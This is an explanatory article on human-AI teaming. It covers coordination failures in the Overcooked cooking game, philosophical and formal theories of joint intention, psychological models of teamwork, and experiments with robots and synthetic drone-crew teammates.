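# Human-AI teaming: how people and artificial agents coordinate when their intentions and policies differ

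## What is a human-agent team, and how do intent and policy differ within it?

Human-AI teaming is the study and design of teams in which people and artificial agents work towards a shared goal. An artificial agent is a computer program that chooses its own actions, such as a character in a video game, a drone that plans its own search route, or an assistant built on a large language model that edits files and sends messages. Research on all-human teams is much older, with field studies of military units going back to the 1950s and 1960s. A difficulty particular to mixed teams is that a person and a program can have the same goal and still get in each other's way, because the program cannot detect what the person plans to do or because its habits for doing the job differ from the person's.

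### Teams and tools

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military uses of AI by a committee of the US National Academies, adopts an earlier definition of a human-AI team: at least one person and at least one AI system that must work together and coordinate for the task to succeed. Such a team differs from a person with good equipment because its members are interdependent. A soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but none of these has a role of its own or adjusts its work to the soldier's. The committee also does not count a group of people as a team if they report separately to one officer and each gets separate orders back.

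On this account, an AI system counts as a team member if it takes on a role, acts with some independence, and does work that other members' work depends on. So a human-agent team is one or more people and one or more artificial agents whose actions depend on one another as they pursue a shared goal. Two members are enough, and the game experiments usually pair one person with one agent, although most research on human teams deals with three or more.

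The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the word "teammate" for software. He expects it to leave users "misled, deceived, and disappointed", and prefers terms such as "supertools" or "active appliances", which make clear that the person is in control. The committee conceded in 2022 that existing systems fell well short of what a good teammate does, but it kept the word, partly because armed forces have long worked with dogs and other animals, and partly because calling two things teammates does not make them equal in ability or authority. Much of this disagreement is about what designers should promise users. Someone who agrees with Shneiderman can still accept the functional definition, because a "supertool" that acts on its own alongside a person creates the same coordination problem.

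Team researchers also divide a member's work into taskwork and teamwork. Taskwork is the job itself, including its procedures, equipment, and skills, such as flying an aircraft or reading a chart. Teamwork lets members coordinate their jobs, and includes knowing who is responsible for what, who needs which information, and when. A program can be excellent at taskwork but poor at teamwork, which researchers now usually observe in a cooking game.

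### The kitchen

Overcooked is a commercial video game in which players run a kitchen together. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of it because existing test environments did not make coordination hard enough. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that more than 700 papers use this version to study zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating well with a partner never met in training.

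Two chefs move on a grid of squares. At each time step, a chef moves up, down, left or right, stays put, or "interacts" with whatever is in front of it to pick up, put down or serve something. To make a soup, the chefs put three onions in a pot, let it cook for 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns both players 20 points, no matter who did the work, and the aim is to serve as many as possible before time runs out. Each chef and each counter square can hold only one object at a time.

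Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, each with a different coordination problem. In Cramped Room, the chefs keep bumping into each other. Asymmetric Advantages gives each chef a position better suited to some jobs than to others. Coordination Ring is a loop that both chefs must travel without blocking it. In Forced Coordination, neither chef can serve a soup alone. Counter Circuit is a loop around a central counter, and the chefs can save a lot of walking by passing onions across it.

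*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) points out that the chefs must agree at two levels to play well. They have to divide up the sub-tasks, so that they do not both fetch a dish when only one soup is cooking, and they have to move without colliding.

At one moment in Counter Circuit, the person on the onion side sets an onion on the central counter, within reach of the agent on the pot side, and turns back for another. The agent's hands are empty, but it walks past the onion and goes the long way round to fetch its own from the dispenser.

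Agents often fail to respond when a person sets up a useful action for them. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) paired people with four kinds of agent, each trained with a leading method, and counted how often a person made it possible for the agent to do something useful, such as by putting an onion within its reach. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the agents did not act on between 70 and 98 per cent of these opportunities, depending on the training method. The count presumably includes some onions that the person did not mean as an offer, so it is an upper bound on the number of offers the agents ignored. The teams often made the soups anyway, because a single chef can do every step in this kitchen.

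### The same scene as a game

Researchers describe the kitchen as a two-player cooperative Markov game. The state is everything true of the kitchen at one time step, including where both chefs stand, what they hold, what is on each counter, and how full the pots are. An action is one of the six moves. The reward is the number of points a step earns. A policy is the rule, learned or written, that a player uses to choose an action in each situation. For example, part of a policy might be "If there is an onion on the counter and my hands are empty, pick it up." The agent in the scene evidently follows a different rule in that situation.

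In symbols, $S$ is the set of states, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the actions open to the person and to the agent. A transition function $T$ gives the next state once both have moved. The reward is

$$R(s, a_1, a_2)$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a_1$ the person's action and $a_2$ the agent's. There is one $R$ for both players, and this is what makes the game cooperative. The person acts by a policy $\pi_1$ and the agent by a policy $\pi_2$. What the pair can expect to earn over a whole game is

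$$J(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s^t, a_1^t, a_2^t)\right]$$

The sum is over time steps $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness, and $\gamma$ is a number no greater than one that can make later points count for less.

$J$ depends on both policies, so neither policy has a score of its own. Leaving onions on the counter, for example, helps if the partner collects them and wastes time otherwise. A designer controls only the agent's policy, $\pi_2$, so the sensible target is the one that scores highest on average over all the people the agent might meet. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) writes this as maximising $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1 \sim P_H}[J(\pi_1, \pi_2)]$, where $P_H$ is the distribution of human policies.

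Nobody knows $P_H$. The easiest way around this is self-play, which trains an agent by pairing it with copies of itself. In effect, self-play maximises $J(\pi, \pi)$, the score of a policy partnered with itself, so the objective includes no human partner.

The formalism so far does not include intent, which is a person's goal together with their plan for reaching it. In the scene, the goal is soup and the plan is a relay across the counter. The state records the onion but not the plan to relay it.

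### Asymmetry in policy and intent

In *Adaptive Agent Architecture for Real-time Human-Agent Teaming*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2021) tested an agent that changes its policy to suit its partner in Team Space Fortress, a game in which two spaceships cooperate to destroy a fortress. Their abstract describes human-agent teaming as involving an "asymmetry in policy and intent not present in human teams". Human teams may have this asymmetry too, since people also differ in skill and keep plans to themselves. *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together* (2025) finds physical and cognitive asymmetries in teams of people and animals as well, where they limit how far each member understands the team's overall goal.

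Ni and colleagues never define the phrase. The two definitions that follow are a reading of it and go further than their paper does.

Intent asymmetry is a difference in the two sides' goals, or in what each knows about the other's goal. Policy asymmetry is a difference in how they act in the same situation, including differences in speed, skill, perception and habit.

In the cooking game Overcooked, a difference in intent or in policy can leave an onion sitting on the counter. The agent may not have recognised that its partner was passing it the onion. The whole kitchen is visible to both players, so *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats the game as a test where all the difficulty comes from the partner's behaviour. An onion left for a partner looks exactly like one that someone put down to free their hands for a dish. To tell them apart,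 an agent needs the history, for instance that the person has done this three times and gone back for more each time. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend that an agent's policy take in past states and actions as well as the current state.

Or perhaps the agent did register the relay, in that its internal state carried the information that the person would keep supplying onions at that spot. It walked past because its training had never rewarded collecting onions from the counter, and it still rated the trip to the dispenser highest. This is a failure of policy, so better inference would not fix it. The agent needs a wider range of actions, whereas in the first case it needs better evidence about the person, or a person who can tell it what they intend.

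These look identical from the outside, and the figures from Biswas and colleagues cannot separate them, but looking inside the agent might. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with an extra output that predicts the next state of the game, which it cannot do well without anticipating its partner's move. The agent predicted artificial partners' movements at well above chance. If such an agent correctly predicted the person's next delivery but still left the onion where it was, that would point to a difference in policy.

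The assistance game is a formal model of intent asymmetry. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) adds a term $\theta$ to the shared reward, which becomes $R(s, a_1, a_2; \theta)$. This term represents what the person wants, and only the person observes it. Both sides still earn the same reward, but the assistant has to work out from the person's behaviour what earns it. In a coding task described in *AssistanceZero* (2025), $\theta$ is the set of tests that the finished program should pass. The 2016 version keeps $\theta$ fixed, whereas *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets it change from one round to the next, which seems closer to how people behave. The onion scene is a milder case than any of these, since both sides know that a soup earns them the same points and only the person's route to it is private.

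The person and the agent can also have different goals. Yu and colleagues model this by giving one player a second, hidden reward alongside the official one. In their example, a kitchen has orders for onion soup and tomato soup. Tomatoes take more walking and onions are the better choice, but some people use tomatoes anyway. An agent whose training partners had all settled on onion soup ignored the person's tomatoes and put onions into the same pot, which made a worthless mixture. When real participants played in this kitchen, agents from three earlier training methods never added a tomato to a pot that someone had started with tomatoes. It is hard to attribute this failure to intent or policy alone, because the person's goal was hidden from the agent and the agent had also learned no routine in which tomatoes were useful.

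Policy asymmetry has at least five sources:

- Speed: Team Space Fortress runs at 30 frames a second, and an agent sends its actions straight to the game engine while a person has to press keys.
- Perception: the person in that game looks at a picture on a screen, and the agent reads a list of exact positions, velocities and angles.
- Skill: pairs of agents in Ni and colleagues' library destroyed 6.03 fortresses a minute on average, against 2.60 for pairs of people in an earlier experiment.
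- Training partners: an agent that learned by self-play has only ever worked with a partner that shares all its habits, and no person does.
- Consistency over time: people change their approach in the middle of a game, while a trained agent usually keeps one fixed policy.

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* that the policy of an agent built on a large language model may change between sessions because a developer updates the model, an operator rewrites its instructions or adds a tool, or the agent's stored memory of past sessions changes what it retrieves. A person who has learned to work around the agent's usual behavior may find without warning that it has changed by the following week.

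## What does the theory of human teamwork say a team needs?

People who work together also start with private plans and different habits, yet they often manage to act as a team. Philosophers have tried to define the state of mind this requires, and psychologists have looked for the behaviours that make some teams work better than others. Computer scientists took up the philosophers' question in the 1990s because they wanted to specify programs that could cooperate.

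### Sharing an intention

Two strangers on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to each other so as not to collide, but they are not walking together. The philosopher Michael Bratman has spent decades on what the strangers lack. In a 1992 paper he gave three features of what he called shared cooperative activity:

- Mutual responsiveness: each person adjusts what they do and intend to what the other does and intends.
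- Commitment to the joint activity: each person intends that the two of them do this thing.
- Commitment to mutual support: each person is prepared to help the other do their part.

Support is the hardest of these to define, since people may help only in exchange for something. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) explains that Bratman settled for requiring only that each person would help the other in at least some relevant circumstances.

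Bratman (2022) gives a later, more exact version in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, using the example of two people who share an intention to travel to Boston. Each intends that they both go, and that they go partly because the other intends it too, which rules out forcing the other person into the boot of the car. Each also intends that their detailed plans fit together, or "mesh". If one has booked seats on a morning flight and the other means to drive up overnight, their plans do not mesh yet. Each will keep the intention only as long as the other does. All of this is largely out in the open, so each can find out what the other intends.

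Hoffman and Bratman disagree about whether a person can intend something that depends on somebody else's choices. Hoffman thinks not, although he suspects that the dispute is only about wording. Bratman thinks it is possible because the two people's intentions depend on each other. If we both intend to take a trip together, and I know that you will keep going as long as I do, I can be confident that my intention will lead to our taking it. Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together and leaves open whether people can do it in other ways.

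Bratman also denies that sharing an intention always creates an obligation. Someone who shares the plan to go to Boston but won't help with the luggage is irrational, because the refusal conflicts with their own intention. They have wronged their companion only if something else, such as a promise, obliges them to help. Members of a string quartet can follow one another closely while each insists that they have no obligations to one another.

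### The convoy

Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time and coordinate through signs and the rules of the road, but they are not a team.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses an example of two cars to show that a convoy needs more than good individual intentions. Driver A leads, and driver B follows until he knows his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. A then realises that he doesn't know where B lives. A rational person gives up a goal he believes is impossible, so A stops leading, and the arrangement doesn't stop him from speeding off while a puzzled B tries to follow. Alternatively, B recognises the road and pulls over to enjoy the scenery, without considering what A will make of it.

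The convoy can break up even when neither driver has discovered anything. If A makes a turn, B may wrongly conclude that A is lost and make other plans. If B pulls over with car trouble, A may assume that B now knows the way and drive on. Even if A would stop, B may not know that and may keep driving a faulty car for fear that A will misread him. The drivers can have further doubts about each other's beliefs, to any depth.

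Levesque and colleagues begin their repair by defining one person's commitment to a goal $p$. The person believes that $p$ is not yet true and wants it to become true. They keep wanting this until they believe that $p$ is true, that $p$ will never be true, or that their reason for wanting it, $q$, no longer holds.

The definition for one person cannot be extended to two just by replacing belief with mutual belief, where both believe something, both believe that the other believes it, and so on. The extended definition would require both to keep the goal until they mutually believe that it is impossible, but if A alone learns this, he has to drop the goal at once. Releasing them whenever mutual belief lapses would not work either, because any uncertainty about the other driver would then end the convoy.

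Their solution is a "weak goal". A person has a weak goal of $p$ if they are in any one of these states:

- They do not believe that $p$ is true yet, and they want it to be.
- They believe that $p$ is true, and they want this to become mutual belief.
- They believe that $p$ will never be true, and they want this to become mutual belief.

The shared commitment, which Levesque and colleagues call a joint persistent goal, is then

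$$\text{JPG}(p,q) = \text{MB}(\neg p) \wedge \text{MG}(p) \wedge \text{UNTIL}\big[\text{MB}(p) \vee \text{MB}(\Box\neg p) \vee \text{MB}(\neg q)\big]\ \text{WMG}(p)$$

$\text{MB}$ stands for mutual belief. The pair start by mutually believing that the goal $p$ has not yet been reached, and $\text{MG}(p)$ means they mutually believe that both want it. The bracket lists the conditions for dropping the goal. The pair must mutually believe that it has been reached, that it is impossible ($\Box\neg p$ means that $p$ is false from now on), or that the reason for it has gone. Until one of these conditions is met, $\text{WMG}(p)$ holds, meaning they mutually believe that each has at least the weak goal.

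When B recognises his road, he no longer needs to be led, but he still has to tell A, for instance by flashing his lights. A can therefore assume that B is still following unless B signals. A joint intention also requires the pair to mutually believe, throughout the action, that they are doing it. Levesque and colleagues use this requirement to explain why people say "ready" before lifting something heavy and "uh-huh" while someone gives them directions.

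The duty to tell the other driver follows from the definition of the commitment, so it need not be a moral obligation of the kind Bratman doubts. The drawback is that each member has to keep working on the goal even if they suspect their partner has already given up and is on the way to tell them. Levesque and colleagues think this is rational, because each can count on the other to speak up eventually, and because a team whose members quit at the first suspicion would not last.

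They also assume that the pair can always reach mutual belief eventually, which is a strong assumption when messages can get lost. If B merely believes that A thinks B is suspicious, the two don't mutually believe that they share the goal, so by this definition they have no joint commitment, however sincere they both are.

### Agreeing on a recipe

A joint commitment to a goal doesn't settle how to reach it, so two committed people can choose methods that cancel each other out. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) deals with how people reach the goal, using a model called SharedPlans. Its main example is a dinner for which Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together.

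In this model, Kate and Dan have to agree on a "recipe" for the whole dinner, which is a set of smaller actions that together produce it. Some of those actions have recipes of their own, and so on down to actions a person can do directly. Kate has to believe that Dan has some way of making his lasagna, but she does not need to know what it is. Their plans also must not conflict, as they would if both needed the same pan at the same time. They are making the dessert together, so both must know how they will make it.

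A SharedPlan is full when the group has settled every part of it, and partial otherwise. For example, the plan is partial if Kate has decided on mushroom puffs but hasn't chosen a recipe. Most real plans are partial most of the time, and a plan can become less complete if someone turns out to be unable to do their share.

Grosz and Kraus also distinguish between intending *to* do something and intending *that* something happen. Kate intends to make the appetizer, which commits her to working out how and eventually doing it. She can have this kind of intention only about her own actions. Dan intends that Kate be able to make the appetizer. He doesn't have to work out how to make mushroom puffs, but he should avoid plans that would get in her way, and he may help her or tell her something she needs to know. If he sees that she needs the pan, for instance, he has a reason to cook his sauce in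 something else.

This gives Grosz and Kraus something like Bratman's commitment to mutual support without a special kind of group intention. The philosopher John Searle had argued that each member of a group has an irreducible "we-intention". Grosz and Kraus objected that a group state of mind is philosophically troublesome and seems to require someone to design all the members of a group together. Their model needs only individual intentions and beliefs, though a great many of them. They concede that it is too strong to require a person to believe they will succeed at anything they intend to do. They would have preferred a threshold of probability but had no workable way to model it.

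The onion left on the counter in Overcooked is a failure at this level, because the two cooks don't share a belief that the recipe includes passing onions across. A joint commitment to the soup would not oblige either cook to mention the onion, because they can still make the soup.

### What psychologists look for in teams

In *Is there a "Big Five" in Teamwork?*, Salas, Sims and Burke (2005) searched 20 years of research on working teams and found more than 138 models of team effectiveness. They criticized nearly all of these models for treating teamwork as a black box. They narrowed the search to teams whose members depend on one another, and picked out the factors that came up most often and seemed to affect performance most. From these they identified five components of teamwork and three coordinating mechanisms that support them.

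| Element | What it involves | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| Team leadership | Directing the work, assigning tasks and motivating people | Someone clarifies who does what |
| Mutual performance monitoring | Keeping accurate track of teammates' work | A member spots a teammate's slip and tells them |
| Backup behaviour | Anticipating what others need and shifting work between members | A member with time to spare takes over part of an overloaded colleague's task |
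| Adaptability | Changing strategy when conditions change | The team notices a change, works out what it means and makes a new plan |
| Team orientation | Taking others into account and putting the team's goals first | Members weigh one another's suggestions |
| Shared mental models (mechanism) | Common knowledge of the task and of how members will interact | Members anticipate one another's needs |
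| Mutual trust (mechanism) | Believing that teammates will do their jobs and protect one another's interests | Members admit mistakes and accept feedback |
| Closed-loop communication (mechanism) | Checking that a message has arrived and that the receiver has understood it | The receiver acknowledges the message and confirms what the sender meant |

Salas and colleagues looked for things that training could improve, so their list leans towards what organisations can change. It also reflects what researchers had chosen to study. Salas and colleagues offered the list partly as a set of propositions to test, but in a later set of 38 articles using the model, just under a third assessed all eight elements.

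Theorists have written the most about shared mental models. *Principles for Measuring Teamwork* describes the hypothesis, developed by Janis Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, that team members build shared structures of knowledge and rely on them to coordinate, and that these structures directly affect how well the team performs. A nurse who knows the steps of an operation and how the surgeon works can have the next instrument ready before the surgeon asks. Similarly, the two drivers in the convoy need fewer signals the more they already know about each other's habits.

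In one test of this, 166 police officers worked in pairs through a simulated operation. All eight elements correlated with outside ratings of the pairs' performance. Only closed-loop communication and shared mental models predicted specific indicators of performance, and shared mental models still did so when the researchers controlled for communication. This fits the hypothesis, but correlations cannot show that shared knowledge caused the better performance, since officers who are good at the job may also tend to see it the same way. The researchers also tested a training programme and found no effect.

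### Joint intentions in software

Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes a practical test of the formal theories, in which teams of programs piloted helicopters in a commercial simulator for military training. In the first version, programmers wrote a separate coordination plan for each situation they could foresee. This worked with two or three pilots but failed in larger exercises in 1995 and 1996. In one run, a commander finished an engagement and flew home, leaving its company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.

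Adding a new plan after every failure did not scale, so Tambe gave the pilots STEAM, a general model of teamwork with 283 rules, none of which mention helicopters. When a pilot selects a team activity, the team's leader broadcasts a request and each of the others confirms in turn. No pilot starts until all have confirmed, and the leader repeats the request if any replies are missing. After that, a pilot that learns the activity is finished, impossible or pointless must tell the others before dropping it. This is the same duty as in the convoy example, and it would have stopped the commander from leaving without telling the others.

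STEAM takes the idea of a hierarchy from SharedPlans. The team commits to a mission and then to each stage of it, while subteams and individuals commit to their own parts. The programmer specifies how the parts depend on each other. For example, if scouting and waiting are both necessary, losing the only scout makes the activity impossible. The pilots then look for a replacement and return home if there is none.

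Telling everyone everything would be slow, and in hostile territory it would be dangerous. The theory asks for mutual belief and leaves open how a team gets it, so a pilot can keep quiet if the others probably know already. Let $B$ be the benefit to the team of ending an activity properly, $C_c$ the cost of a message, $\tau$ the probability that the others do not know, and $C_{mt}$ the cost of the mix-up that would follow. Sending the message is worth $B - C_c$ and staying silent is worth $B - \tau C_{mt}$ on average. The pilot should therefore send it only if

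$$\tau C_{mt} > C_c$$

A message is worth sending if there is a one-in-ten chance that the others missed something and a mix-up would do 50 times as much harm as sending the message. The pilots do not announce passing a landmark in clear weather, because everyone can see it and little depends on it. They do announce an enemy tank, even though the others have probably seen it, because the harm would be very great if they had not.

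A pilot may also be unsure whether the tank is a real threat to the plan. If $\delta$ is the probability that it is, and $C_n$ is the nuisance of a false alarm, the condition becomes

$$\delta \tau C_{mt} > C_c + (1-\delta)C_n$$

When that would be too much of a nuisance, a pilot can send a milder message that reports a possible threat without calling off the activity.

Tambe compared pilots that used the rule with "cautious" pilots that always communicated and "reckless" ones that communicated only when a mix-up would have very serious consequences. In teams of four on the attack mission, under six sets of conditions, the pilots using the rule completed the mission every time. They sent more messages when visibility was poor and fewer when messages carried a higher penalty. The cautious team also succeeded every time, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, and with more than six pilots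 the simulation could no longer run in real time. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position under normal conditions.

On a transport mission, though, the reckless team needed only one or two messages, far fewer than the team using the rule sent, which suggests that the rule still produced many unnecessary messages. The reckless team did badly only when Tambe made the transport helicopters arrive late. How well the rule works also depends on the costs that designers supplied and on the pilots' estimates of probability, which were no finer than low, medium or high.

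### What each member has to bring

All of these accounts assume that members can recognise one another's goals. Bratman's travellers know each other's intentions, and Kate and Dan can talk about dinner. But when Tambe moved STEAM to simulated soccer, the players were poor at working out what others on the field were doing and could not even tell when a teammate's pass had failed. They used only 110 of STEAM's 283 rules, largely because many of the others depend on noticing what a teammate is doing.

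Members also have to be predictable. A can keep driving without a signal only because he knows what B would do if something changed. Each of STEAM's pilots judged whether the others had committed to an activity mostly from its own place in the plan. It estimated what information they had by assuming that any pilot in the same place could detect what it detected. Both shortcuts are reasonable when all members have the same rules and sensors, but they are much less safe when members differ in either.

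Predictions will sometimes be wrong even in a well-matched team, so members must be able to notice and repair misunderstandings. Salas and colleagues cover this under monitoring and closed-loop communication. In STEAM, a pilot that wrongly assumes everyone is ready will set off early, then receive messages from teammates still asking for confirmation. It treats these messages as evidence of its mistake, stops, and goes through the agreement again with the rest of the team.

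## Does that theory hold when one member is artificial?

The pilots in Tambe's simulation could assume a great deal about one another because they all ran the same rules, but a person and a program can't. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) describe what a program would have to do to work as a member of a team with people. They start from four things people need when they act together: an agreement to cooperate, the ability to predict one another, the ability to direct one another, and common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge and assumptions they share.

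### The basic compact

Klein and colleagues call this usually unstated agreement the Basic Compact. Each party accepts some common goals, which may mean postponing its own, and agrees to repair misunderstandings it notices. Anyone who intends to drop out must signal this to the others, as the drivers in the convoy had to. The compact also covers motorists on separate journeys, since each relies on the others to follow the rules of the road. A driver rushing a passenger to hospital may have good reason to break it, and can turn on the hazard lights to warn others that the car is no longer predictable.

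Maintaining a compact takes work. At an army exercise the researchers watched, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to check.

In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter such an agreement. They expected that some agents might eventually take part in a limited one, much as a young child or a novice does.

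One obstacle is that people often guess what a teammate is thinking by imagining themselves in the same position, which rarely works with a machine. Airline pilots are sometimes unsure what their flight management system is doing, why, or what it will do next. Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If ice on a wing makes an aircraft pull to one side, the autopilot corrects for this without alerting the crew, who may learn of it only when the autopilot is near its limit and they have to take over. A human copilot might mention the pull earlier. Designers usually add an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but it tends to go off too early or too late.

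Some of the challenges also conflict. An agent that adapts to its operator's way of working becomes harder to predict, so the operator may be reluctant to adapt in return. Signalling and checking take time and effort, so a team that did them constantly would have little of either left for its task.

### Three requirements for a designer

An engineer can't build much from a list of ten challenges. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, reduced most of it to three requirements. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already named the first and last of these:

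- Observability: members can see the relevant parts of one another's state and knowledge, and can interpret what they see.
- Predictability: members act regularly enough for others to rely on them when planning.
- Directability: members can influence one another's behaviour, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

| Challenge | What the agent has to do | Where it fits in coactive design |
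|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic Compact | Accept the joint goal and its own role, and signal if it cannot continue | Predictability |
| 2. Adequate models | Track what others intend and whether they are in difficulty | Predictability |
| 3. Mutual predictability | Act in ways others can foresee, and foresee what they will do | Predictability |
| 4. Directability | Let people change its behaviour as priorities change | Directability |
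| 5. Revealing status and intentions | Show its goals, condition, limits and next actions | Observability |
| 6. Interpreting signals | Work out what pauses, pace and other cues mean | Observability |
| 7. Goal negotiation | Discuss and revise goals when the situation changes | Directability |
| 8. Collaboration | Treat plans as provisional | Throughout the method |
| 9. Attention management | Point others to what matters without swamping them | Observability |
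| 10. Cost control | Keep the effort of coordinating down | Not directly addressed |

The requirements apply in both directions. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues noted in an earlier paper on the method that a person can help a robot find its way only if the robot's navigation software accepts outside guidance.

None of the three requires a robot to have the kind of beliefs or commitments that philosophers describe. This makes them practical, since a designer can check whether an operator can see a robot's next step, but would struggle to check whether the robot shares an intention.

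### Picking up a hose

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition that the US military research agency DARPA held in simulation. Operators worked with a humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn on a valve.

The method starts with an interdependence analysis. The designer breaks the task into steps, then judges how well each member could do each step and how much the other could help. Sometimes the help is necessary because one member lacks an ability. Johnson and colleagues call this hard interdependence. In soft interdependence, help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable, and they suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how they handle it. These are some of the steps in picking up the hose:

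| Step | The robot | The operator | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out footsteps | Must do this itself | Can hardly help, because of the delay | Very reliable walking software |
| Recognise the hose | Cannot | Finds it easy | A camera view, and a way to tell the robot where the hose is |
| Position the hand | Can, but not reliably | Can, but not reliably | Ways for either to try and for the operator to correct the robot |
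| Check the grasp | Cannot | Can, from the right angle | A view that the operator can rotate, since the hand hides the hose |

Each gap leads to specific requirements. Because the robot could not recognise the hose, the operator had to be able to see it (observability) and tell the robot where it was (directability). The operator dragged a virtual hose into place on the screen, and the robot used that position to plan its approach. To position the hand, the operator moved a virtual arm that turned red if the real one could not reach that pose, which made the robot's limits predictable before it moved.

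The analysis also explained why the team's attempt to automate the grasp kept failing. The team had recorded a successful attempt and had the robot replay it as a script, but neither the operator nor the robot could check the grasp. Playing the script one step at a time helped, but a bad step still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could preview, change, repeat or skip a step. Over five competition runs, the team used 50 scripts, about half of them without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered from all eight.

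The team came first out of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. But a competition cannot separate the effect of the design method from a team's other strengths, and this team had also put a lot of work into its walking software. The operator always knew the goal, and the robot never had to guess it. Designers have continued to develop the approach. *A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies* (2025) applies the idea of joint activity to disaster robots, although *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022) reports that engineers still mostly use tools made for designing individual behaviour.

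### A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

A more direct test of the theory is to give an artificial agent a job that a person normally does and compare the teams. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, did this with three-member crews who flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled height and speed, and a photographer took the pictures. They communicated by text chat and depended on one another. For example, the pilot needed the navigator's restrictions for each point on the route, and the photographer needed the pilot to keep to a height and speed that suited the camera.

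Ten crews had a synthetic pilot, ten had an inexperienced human pilot, and ten had an experimenter who knew the job well. The synthetic pilot was a computational model of human cognition. *The Synthetic Teammate as a Team Player in Command-and-Control Teams* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a "full-fledged synthetic teammate".

Crews with the synthetic pilot did as well on the overall mission as crews with a novice, but they processed targets less efficiently. Crews with the experimenter did best. Ten crews of each type are too few to show that the synthetic pilot was as good as a novice, since a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

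The National Academies committee traces the inefficiency to coordination. The synthetic pilot could communicate in restricted English, but it did not anticipate what the others would need to know, so they had to ask, which delayed their work on the targets. Team researchers call offering information unasked "pushing" and requesting it "pulling". In *Team situation awareness within the context of human-autonomy teaming* (2017), Demir, McNeese and Cooke found that crews with the synthetic pilot did less of both than all-human crews, and that more pushing was associated with better performance. The human members also adopted the pilot's habits, and coordination eventually broke down across the crew. So one member who never volunteers information may lead the others to stop doing so. A present-day language model would handle the chat far better, but fluency alone does not ensure that it tells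 teammates what they need to know when they need it.

Some of the trouble may come from what people believe about a synthetic teammate. Cooke and Myers (2013), in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, describe an experiment in which experimenters told two members of an all-human crew of three that the third was a synthetic agent. In preliminary observations, these crews tended to ignore the supposed agent and sent it terser messages than other crews sent to a teammate they believed was a remote human. Demir, McNeese and Cooke, in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, used the same deception to study how the label affects a crew's behaviour and performance.

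Later research examined trust. In *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019), a hidden person played the agent, and low-performing teams trusted it less than other teams did. This could mean that distrust harms performance or that people lose trust in an agent when the team does badly. The National Academies committee also reports that a synthetic teammate can coach people by modeling good coordination. This kind of coaching improved teamwork in mock resuscitation exercises.

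### The dispute over "teammate"

The committee kept the word "teammate" because it finds the term useful for connecting AI design to more than three decades of research on effective teams, though it does not mean that AI systems and people are equals. It also advises against giving AI systems human-like features, since people already attribute human qualities to machines.

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass objected in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007) that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that teammates need, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them. The committee's comparison with working animals, whose minds also differ from people's, answers the point about mental models well but is less convincing about stakes. A dog can get hurt or go hungry, but Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney point out in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) that an AI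 agent may have nothing to lose when a decision goes wrong. The person often remains answerable for that decision.

Those who defend calling AI agents "teammates" can accept most of Shneiderman's concern about keeping people in control. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) count AI agents as team members but still hold that an agent cannot be entirely responsible for a decision. The two sides still disagree about whether the word "teammate" will lead people to forget that limit on an agent's responsibility.

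Evans, Robbins and Bryson make a more political objection in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023). They argue that collaborators have roughly comparable status, whereas a person always chooses a machine's goals, even if the machine chooses how to pursue them. That person may be an employer whose interests differ from those of the people working with the machine. Human employees also work towards goals that somebody else has set, but they can object to a goal or resign over it. The committee was writing about armed forces, where such conflicts of interest are easy to miss because everyone is supposed to serve the same command.

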